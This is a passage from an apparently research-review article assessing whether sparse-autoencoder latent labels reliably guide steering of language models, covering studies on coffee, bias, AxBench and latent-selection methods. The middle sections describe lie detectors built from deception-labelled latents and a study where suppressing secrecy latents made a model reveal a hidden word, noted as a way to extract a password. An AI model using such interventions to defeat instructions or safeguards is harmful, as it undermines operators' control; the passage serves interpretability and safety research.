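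The first four rows are successes. The first coffee latent also fired on coffee in German and Japanese, and it fired more strongly the more closely a sentence was related to coffee. The regret latent is also encouraging, because it shows that a label can lead to a useful latent even when the behaviour, such as expressing sadness, isn't tied to a few words.

The labels in the coffin and photography rows are too narrow. The latent labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead, so the word changed but the subject didn't. A latent labelled as about Morocco similarly fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". The exposure latent fires on the word "exposure" in contexts involving chemicals, new ideas and cameras, but its label omits cameras.

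The last two rows are harder to interpret. The pigeon latent fires on "Racing Pigeon", so its label may correctly describe some of its triggers but not its effect. The tennis latent did make the model talk about tennis when Ronge and colleagues raised the coefficient to 2, so its label was probably right and the first attempt was too weak. But a higher coefficient isn't always better. A latent about coffee and health made the model mention coffee at a coefficient of 5, but at 6 and 8 the model's first answer was hot tea, and at 8 its grammar started to get worse.

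The result may also be partly due to chance. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes their outputs reproducible but leaves each comparison with only one sample per setting. If the model was nearly as likely to write "soccer" as "baseball", almost any small change could have switched the word. Steering with random latents at the same strength would have shown how often this happens.

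Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. That is a good argument for checking a latent before using it, but their results are only examples and can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong.

### Several latents with the same label

Users searching by label also have to find the right latent among many similar ones. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", so a user choosing among them by label alone would have to guess. Yet the three fired on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when amplified, and one of them was the latent that fires on "coffin".

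Latents whose labels differ in wording can be just as hard to tell apart. Layer 18 has five latents about coffee, whose labels mention drinks, related terms, experiences, cafés and cultural significance. For each label, Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words or phrases that should suit it best, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the latent about cafés. They compared how strongly all five latents fired on each list, relative to each latent's maximum. The latent with the matching label ranked highest on only two of the five lists. The lists are short and the researchers wrote them, so their choice of phrases may explain some of the mismatches.

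One of the five, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", actually depended on the words before the drink. It fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but did not fire on "coffee" by itself. A user who suppressed this latent to remove all mentions of coffee would miss many of them and would also alter sentences about poison.

The most extreme mismatch was a layer 15 latent whose label was about discussions of climate change. It fires on nearly 97% of tokens, so zeroing it would alter practically every text. Ronge and colleagues list five other latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens, with labels on subjects such as financial regulation and institutional oversight. A user can easily catch this kind of error by checking how often a latent fires before clamping it.

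### Latents compared with other ways to steer

Even when a latent produces the right topic, another method might do so more reliably. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several intervention methods on ten easy targets: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. They used Neuronpedia labels to find latents for these topics in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The models then generated 30 tokens for each of 210 open-ended prompts, such as one asking for a favourite joke. An intervention counted as successful if the target word or phrase appeared in the output.

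To amplify a latent, Bhalla and colleagues set it to a multiple of the highest activation of any latent on the token. The alternatives included:

- the logit lens used in reverse, so that raising a word's score on the output side gives a change to the activation vector;
- the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation to the logit lens;
- linear probes and steering vectors, both derived from 200 pairs of sentences with and without the topic;
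- a prompt that asks the model to talk about the topic.

The two lenses generally had the highest success rates among the methods that change activations. They inserted the target word about half the time or slightly more, with little loss of coherence. The SAE latents needed larger changes to reach the same success rate and damaged the text more. Prompting did better than all of them, but it wasn't an option for GPT-2 Small, which doesn't follow instructions.

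Bhalla and colleagues blame noisy labels for the poor results of the SAE latents. They give the example of a latent labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes represents beans, including coffee beans, so intervening on it raises mentions of coffee only some of the time. This is a plausible case of a misdirected intervention, but they didn't test how much such errors contributed to the poor results.

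At least three other causes could have contributed. The test counts only the target word, so if that word were "coffee", a continuation about espresso and baristas would fail. This favours the lenses, which act directly on the scores of particular words. Some of the latents may also have been input latents, which fire on a word without promoting it. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAE latents mostly represent text the model has already read. They found that amplifying SAE latents changed the activation vector in a direction almost perpendicular to the change made by either lens, even when both methods succeeded.

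Reconstruction error is another possible cause of the damage, because Bhalla and colleagues did not add the SAE's error back. The error was 38% as long as the activation vector in Gemma and 164% as long in GPT-2 Small; the latter is worse than replacing the vector with zeros. When the models ran on these reconstructions without any clamp, their text stayed about as coherent as usual, so the error can't easily explain all the damage. But it helps explain why the SAE interventions looked so large, since the comparison counts the error as part of the change.

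The success measure can also count an intervention as successful when few people would want it. With the yoga latent amplified, Gemma completed a sentence about the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted with "a yoga class in a tree", which contains the target word.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried three broader targets: religious language, gendered language and French. No method that changes activations worked consistently across models and targets, and prompting was usually better, especially for French. SAE latents often caused repetition or nonsense, such as a statement that the piano was "a Christian Muslim". The researchers had chosen these targets partly because the SAEs had latents with suitable labels, so the failures weren't caused by a lack of such latents.

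### Steering against bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration by testing whether steering could also reduce social bias in Claude's answers, a more practical target than coffee. According to Ronge and colleagues, the study tested 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amplifying the one labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's bias score on a standard question-answering test. Choosing a latent by its label therefore worked here for a behaviour that no single word identifies.

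Labels about discrimination were less helpful. Anthropic warned that latents with these labels could affect answers on the subject without making them predictably more or less discriminatory. Someone trying to reduce bias also needs to know whether to strengthen or weaken the latent.

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives sample outputs for a latent labelled "Gender bias awareness", using a sentence that begins "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some calling the nurse "she" and another "he". Greater awareness of gender bias might make Claude avoid stereotypes about nurses or bring them up more often, and the label doesn't make clear which to expect.

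*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* summarises Anthropic's result as showing that steering reduced bias but also worsened performance. According to Ronge and colleagues, accuracy on a broad set of exam questions changed little with coefficients between −5 and 5, though it was best with no steering. They object that a latent could pass this test by having little influence on anything. A range of strengths that preserves accuracy is useful only if steering also produces the intended effect within that range.

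Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), developed by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024), is a method for removing bias from a classifier built on a language model. The classifier had learned from biased data to rely on gender. Removing latents related to gender from its computation made it less biased on Bias in Bios, a task that uses people's biographies. Marks and colleagues presented the result as a practical use of SAEs.

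*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later post, argues that the task is too simple to support that claim. Biographies reveal gender through words such as "she" and "his", so latents for particular words may be enough to remove the bias. If so, the success is closer to suppressing a few words than to controlling a model's attitude to gender. The method is still useful for a classifier whose bias depends on those words, but its success here is weaker evidence that a person could find and remove a prejudice that shows up in varied language.

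### Labels as a shortlist

A wrong label does less harm if it only puts a latent on a shortlist and another test decides whether to use it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a lie detector this way. They collected 1,598 latents from a Llama model, choosing those whose labels matched keywords such as "lie" and "deceit". They then trained a simple classifier to combine the latents' activations over an answer, using 3,250 examples marked as truthful or deceptive.

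In these examples, a deceptive answer contradicts information the model has just received. For instance, a system prompt might mention that an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the model might then tell the company's finance chief that nothing unusual had happened. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Training the classifier compensates for bad labels. If a latent is labeled as being about lying but fires on something irrelevant, training can set its weight near zero. If it fires more often on truthful answers, training can make its weight negative. Someone who clamps all the latents from a search has no training step to correct for bad labels.

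The result shows that this large group of latents carries information about lies, even though individual latents with such labels were mostly inactive in the game with hidden leaders. The two findings don't conflict, because the settings differ. But the experiment can't show how much the labels helped, because Cundy and Gleave didn't compare their detector with one trained on 1,598 randomly chosen latents. With so many inputs and labelled examples to learn from, a random group might also have done quite well. Cundy and Gleave did compare their detector with one trained directly on the activation vectors, which outperformed it, reaching 0.993, and also did better when both had only 300 training examples. They used the latents only to detect lies and didn't clamp any of them.

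Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used steering itself to filter their shortlist of latents. They used Qwen3-4B and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer computes from its input. Their 100 prompts give the model a secret word, tell it to keep the word hidden, and then ask for it. They call an answer deceptive if it doesn't reveal the word, though most people would probably call this obeying an instruction to keep a secret.

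They chose latents in three steps:

1. They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and traced which latents these words influenced on the way to the answer.
2. They noted the latents with labels about secrecy, concealment or negation.
3. They multiplied each latent's activation by 6 or by −4, and kept the latent only if this changed whether the model revealed the word.

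They report 112 latents, but only 108 are distinct because some are listed more than once. Two of the labels mention deception, while most are about secrets, hiding or privacy. The labels were useful in that sense, because latents labelled for secrecy did influence whether the model kept a secret.

Lim and colleagues then steered with the ten latents that appeared in the most prompts. Multiplying their activations by −4 made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had withheld it. Multiplying them by 6 made it withhold the word on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it. But the same amplification made it reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had withheld it. If these latents simply represented concealment, amplifying them should not have made the model reveal the word, so some of the changes may come from general disruption.

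The suppression result has another possible explanation. The search started from the words in the prompt that told the model to keep the secret. Suppressing the latents that respond to those words may prevent the model from following the instruction, so it answers the question as it normally would. This would be an effective way to extract a password, but it wouldn't show that the latents control deception in a model that lies for its own ends.

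The controls are also weaker than they appear. Lim and colleagues found that the ten chosen latents did significantly better than 100 random groups of ten from the same list. But every latent on that list had already passed the label and steering tests, so the comparison can't show whether either test picks better latents than chance. The method also multiplies existing activations, so it has no effect on an inactive latent. Each of the chosen ten was active in at least 55% of the prompts, while many of the others were probably inactive in most of them, which may explain some of the difference.

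Lim and colleagues also tested the two latents with the most connections to the other eight, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Suppressing these two made the model reveal the word on all the prompts where it had withheld it, compared with an average of 46% for pairs drawn from the other eight. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but a rank comparison with only 28 such pairs can't produce a value much below 0.03. The difference is still large, and it suggests that latents with similar labels can vary greatly in how much they influence a behaviour.

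## Whether better labels or better selection correct the aim

Steering may fail because the label is wrong, but the latent may also have little influence on the output, the strength may be unsuitable, or steering with a single latent may be a weak method. Better labels would help only with the first of these problems, while better selection could help with several.

### Steering by label on AxBench

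*AxBench* takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. The researchers sampled 500 labelled latents at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and used each label as a target concept. To steer towards a concept, the SAE method added the decoder direction of the latent with that label. The SAE's score therefore measures whether amplifying a latent produces what its label describes.

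For each concept, the model answers ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. As in the run by Arad and colleagues, a language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen's own run of the benchmark, Gemma, with a latent for alcohol amplified, correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The response was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. In another, with a latent for China amplified, Gemma answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero because it had ignored the instruction.

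Five of the ten instructions are used to choose the strength for each concept, and the other five are used to compute the score. The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is a separate test of how well a method recognises texts that contain the concept. It is measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
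| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoReFT and LoRA train a small number of extra parameters. Difference in means takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The trained methods had the advantage of up to 144 examples per concept, which GPT-4o mini helped to write.

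*AxBench* attributes the SAE's poor steering at least partly to the labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For the next-to-last row, the researchers ignored the original match and chose whichever latent best separated examples with the concept from those without it. Since GPT-4o mini wrote the examples from the label, this amounts to finding a latent that the label describes better. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering did not improve, which suggests that mistakes about where latents fire were not the main problem.

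The linear probe's results support the same conclusion. The probe detects concepts very well but steers worse than the SAE, and a wrong label can't be the reason, because the probe learns each concept from examples. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction, but it is trained both to detect the concept and to produce the right text. Its much higher steering score suggests that the other directions lacked the right effect on the output. A label could still fail to describe that effect, but making it more accurate about inputs wouldn't improve the steering.

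The benchmark only tests whether a method can insert a concept, so the methods may rank differently at removing one, such as flattery.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the benchmark's conclusion about SAEs. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had assigned to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and used the calibrated F1 score to match tags to latents. They counted a latent as predicting a tag for a post if it fired on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the best for each latent-tag pair. This favours latents that fire throughout a text on a subject over latents for a single word.

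Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They used 11 forums, including cooking, law and sports, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They developed the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums and held out layer 17 and the other four forums, so the results there test whether the method generalizes.

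The SAEs scored higher than in *AxBench*, and for several forums they roughly matched the benchmark's published score for LoRA, but they remained below prompting. The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the benchmark, where the targets were Neuronpedia labels, and did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests the tags are easier targets, so LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too.

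### Strength, simpler labels and selection

Jørgensen and Hansen changed more than the source of the labels, so the gain could have other causes. One is how they set the steering strength. They chose it separately for each latent from 20 values, using 15 instructions to choose and five to evaluate, and averaged the results over repeated splits. Tuning per latent can help because latents need different strengths, as *Look Before You Steer* also found. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the benchmark had used one value for every latent, but *AxBench* reports choosing the best strength for each concept and scaling it by the latent's maximum activation. Tuning per latent was therefore not new, although tuning with more strengths and instructions may have helped a little.

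A rerun of the old labels also makes it unlikely that strength explains the whole gain. Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated 100 random latents using the latents' Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were largely consistent with the published ones. If they tuned these latents in the same way, the better tuning had little effect by itself.

Simpler labels are a more serious alternative explanation. "Baseball" is easier to write about than many of Neuronpedia's longer descriptions and easier for the judge to recognise, so the judge could give higher ratings even if the SAE steered no better than before.

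Jørgensen and Hansen reply by looking only at the concept rating, since the other two ratings don't depend on the label. The SAE's concept ratings were well below those for prompting under Neuronpedia's labels, but the gap mostly closed under the tags. If the tags were merely easier to judge, they should have raised both methods' ratings and left the gap in place.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations. If prompting was already rated close to the maximum of 2, an easier label would narrow the gap. The tags are also mostly subjects, such as China or dinosaurs, and adding one direction to the activation vector may introduce a subject more effectively than it produces the patterns that many Neuronpedia labels describe. If so, the SAE would score closer to prompting because the targets suited it, whether or not the labels were more accurate.

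The judge also mistakenly scored some outputs too low. With a latent for "training" amplified, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a latent for Spain amplified, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge again gave it 0. A small trial with Danish students found that people were somewhat more generous than the judge on some ratings, but it found no clear evidence that the judge was biased.

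The most useful experiment for separating the effects of labels and selection keeps Neuronpedia's labels and changes only the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen took the latents their procedure had chosen, restored their Neuronpedia labels, and compared them with random latents that also had Neuronpedia labels. The chosen latents still steered better, even when the procedure left out the output score. New labels can't explain this difference, so part of the gain must come from selection.

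Selection may have worked partly by picking latents whose old labels were already better than average. A latent that closely matches a Stack Exchange tag probably has a clear subject, which an explainer model can easily describe. Choosing different latents is still the practical remedy, because relabelling the random ones would not make them good.

Choosing latents by where they fire helped here but not in *AxBench*, probably because the benchmark fixed its 500 concepts in advance and required a latent for each. Jørgensen and Hansen could search a whole forum's tags and keep only the best matches, so they chose the targets along with the latents. Their result shows that some latents steer well towards an accurately named subject. It is less useful to someone who needs to correct one particular behaviour, because that behaviour may not be among the 50 pairs.

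### Interpretable SAEs and steering

If better labels led to better steering, SAEs whose latents are easier to label should also steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, the researchers scored 1,000 latents with SAEBench's automatic test and sampled 100 of them as concepts for a steering test modelled on *AxBench*.

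They then compared the SAEs in pairs. A pair counts as +1 if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better, and as −1 if it steers worse. The average over all 4,005 pairs is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs in which about 50 latents fire on a token, and disappeared among those in which more than 500 do.

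This modestly supports the idea that labels matter. However, each data point is an entire SAE, so the correlation can't help somebody choose between two latents in the same SAE. The interpretability score also hardly penalises labels that are too broad, so a better measure of label accuracy might correlate more strongly with steering.

The same study proposes a way to choose latents that doesn't use labels. It starts with the model's probabilities for the next token and averages over the k most probable tokens:

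C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

C is low when the model spreads its probability fairly evenly over those k tokens, and high when one token has nearly all of it. The researchers amplify one latent, measure how much C changes, and prefer latents with the largest change in either direction. The paper reverses the scale, describing low values as the confident ones, but this doesn't affect the selection because the rule ignores the sign of the change.

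| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection roughly doubled the steering scores while the labels stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the choice of latent matters. The size of the new rule's lead is less certain. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in its table imply 41%, 37% and 13%. The higher figure may come from averaging percentages over individual SAEs. The researchers also sorted latents into tiers by the change in C and kept the best-performing tier for each SAE. Choosing the tier after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the rule's advantage.

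A large change in C shows that a latent strongly affects the next token, but not whether the effect is the labelled concept, another concept or a breakdown. The rule therefore works best for filtering out weak latents. As with the output score, the averages leave out the concepts whose latents failed the filter.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its improvement after selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The paper presents this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. But improvement is measured as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score, which favors SAEs that start with low scores, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher. The correlation therefore doesn't show that accurate labels are useless for the latents that steer best.

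### Selection by contrasting examples

*Qwen-Scope* describes a way to find latents without searching their labels, so labelling errors can't affect which latents are chosen. A person collects examples that clearly show the target behaviour and others that don't, runs both sets through the SAE, and computes each latent's average activation on each set. The latents with the largest differences become the candidates for steering. To reduce flattery, for example, one could compare flattering and frank answers to the same questions.

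Besides removing Chinese text from an English answer, the Qwen team amplified a latent for classical Chinese, which made the model continue a modern story in a classical literary style. Both effects are easy to see, but each is a single example, with no success rate or comparison with other latents.

Selecting latents by comparing flattering answers with non-flattering ones can also misdirect an intervention. If the flattering answers are also longer or have more exclamation marks, the top latents may represent length or punctuation. Even if the two sets differ only in flattery, a latent may fire on flattery without causing it.

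Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the top latents in such rankings are the best to use. They ranked latents in four ways, including by difference in average activation and by difference in how often they fire. The tasks were making answers less toxic, changing the sentiment of a text, and controlling whether a model relies on its stored knowledge or the prompt when the two conflict.

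Adding more of the top-ranked latents raised the success rate quickly at first, but then the rate levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these sets did better than the original top 100. A few could have done so by luck, so this result alone is weak evidence that the ranking is poor, but it does show that a latent's exact rank is a rough guide at best.

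Because an SAE may split one concept among several latents, their remedy adds to each top-ranked latent others with similar decoder directions, even if these rank lower. Less similar latents get less weight. This raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity in Llama.

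The top five latents selected for reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B included one labeled "expressions of strong frustration or anger" and one for vulgar sexual expressions, both of which a search would probably have found. They also included one labeled "medical test results and their implications" and one about differing perspectives in relationships. Either these last two labels are wrong or the ranking picked irrelevant latents. Liu and colleagues didn't steer with each latent separately, so we can't tell which.

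### What a ranking can't establish

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why no ranking by activation can guarantee a good choice. A clamp may move a model's activation vector in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary prompts, so those prompts provide no evidence of how the output would change. Two models could then have the same activations and outputs on every prompt in the sample but respond differently to the clamp. Any score computed only from those activations and outputs would be the same for both models.

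A gradient provides the missing information, because it measures how the output would respond to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues use it much as GradSAE does, to predict the effect of setting a latent to zero. They illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that ranked first by a statistical score hardly changed this. Zeroing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though it altered the activation vector only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. (They chose this example after seeing the overall results.)

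Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether zeroing a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases where zeroing had any effect. Linear probes did so in 17–35%, which is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because they read only the last token and predict no change when a latent fires only on earlier ones. Sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probes.

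The theory rules out a guarantee that ranking by activation will work, but it may still work in practice, as it did for Jørgensen and Hansen. The gradient is also limited, because it is accurate for small changes and many clamps are large. It also requires a particular answer whose probability can be measured, and flattery has no single such answer.

Even with good selection, an SAE may perform worse than a simpler method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reports an experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues on making Llama 3.1 8B answer in 32 languages. Difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 when they applied it to the activation vectors and 42.3 on SAE latents. An English prompt scored 67.7. Neither version of difference in means needs labels, so labels can't explain the gap between them. The two versions used different layers, and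 the survey notes that the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks, where latents usually did better than a difference in means on the activation vectors. In reducing toxicity in Llama 2 7B, for example, latents had a success rate of 80.8%, compared with 67.9% for the difference in means. The better method therefore depends on the task, and anyone who plans to use a clamp has to test it on the task at hand.

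### Checks before a clamp

These results justify several checks on the few latents that somebody is about to clamp. Each can detect problems that the others miss.

The label needs testing on texts designed to expose its errors. Some should fit the label in unusual ways, to show whether it is too broad. Others should resemble those texts without fitting the label, to show whether it is too narrow or wrong. *AxBench* gives a convenient method for producing the second kind. A language model lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes texts that use them in another sense. For a label about rivers, one such text might mention a bank that lends money. The harder passages from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* would also work.

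This check can miss arbitrary gaps, such as those from absorption. It also can't show that the latent is the best choice. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many latents may fit the same adequate label. The check also provides no information about the latent's effect on the output.

Measuring that effect requires steering the model on prompts that were not used to choose the latent or the steering strength. This catches latents that fire correctly but have no effect when steered, and corrections that worked on one prompt by luck. For suppression, the prompts must reliably produce the unwanted behaviour without the clamp, or there will be nothing to correct. They should also cover varied requests.

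Trying several steering strengths in both directions is worthwhile. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3 1.7B whose strongest activations suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When they amplified the latent, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, often incoherently, and at the highest strength the disclaimers disappeared, the opposite of what the label would lead a person to expect. Held-out prompts still can't reveal problems with kinds of requests they don't include, and a language model that judges the answers may make mistakes, so a person should read some of the answers.

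A comparison with random latents shows whether the chosen latent matters. If random latents at the same strength have the same effect, the effect can't be attributed to choosing the latent by its label. The random latents should change the activation vectors by about as much as the chosen one does. When the clamp sets latents to zero, the random latents must also be active on the same prompts, because zeroing an inactive latent changes nothing and would make the chosen one look effective by comparison.

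Random changes are not harmless, however. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, adding random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A good latent differs from a random one in the kind of change it causes. The comparison can't detect a latent that reliably produces something close to the target instead of the target itself. For instance, a latent that makes the model curt would reduce flattery far more than a random one, and so pass the comparison.

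Prompting is the obvious baseline, since writing "do not flatter the user" takes a minute. In *AxBench*, prompting beat the SAE latent on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. A clamp that does no better than an instruction is hard to justify, because it adds a risk of hidden damage. The comparison may miss the cases where a clamp would be most useful, such as when users write prompts designed to override the instruction. If those prompts are the reason for using a clamp, the test has to include them.

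Finally, one should test all the chosen latents together, at their final strengths, on behaviour the clamp isn't supposed to change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents in Qwen3 1.7B that they could suppress one at a time without harming the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the answers kept their grammatical structure but had placeholder text in place of content. A strict test found placeholders in seven of 72 answers, compared with six of 2,400 when the researchers instead added random directions that distorted the activation vectors by a similar amount.

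Common automatic tests for damaged text look for loops and abnormal length. In some of these experiments, they detected no damage even though vocabulary diversity had fallen to a third of normal. Measuring vocabulary diversity and reading some of the answers would catch this. Methods that predict side effects before steering can help decide which latents to test, but they can't replace the test. Recipes and exam questions won't show whether the clamp has weakened the model's refusals, so the unrelated prompts should also include some harmful requests.
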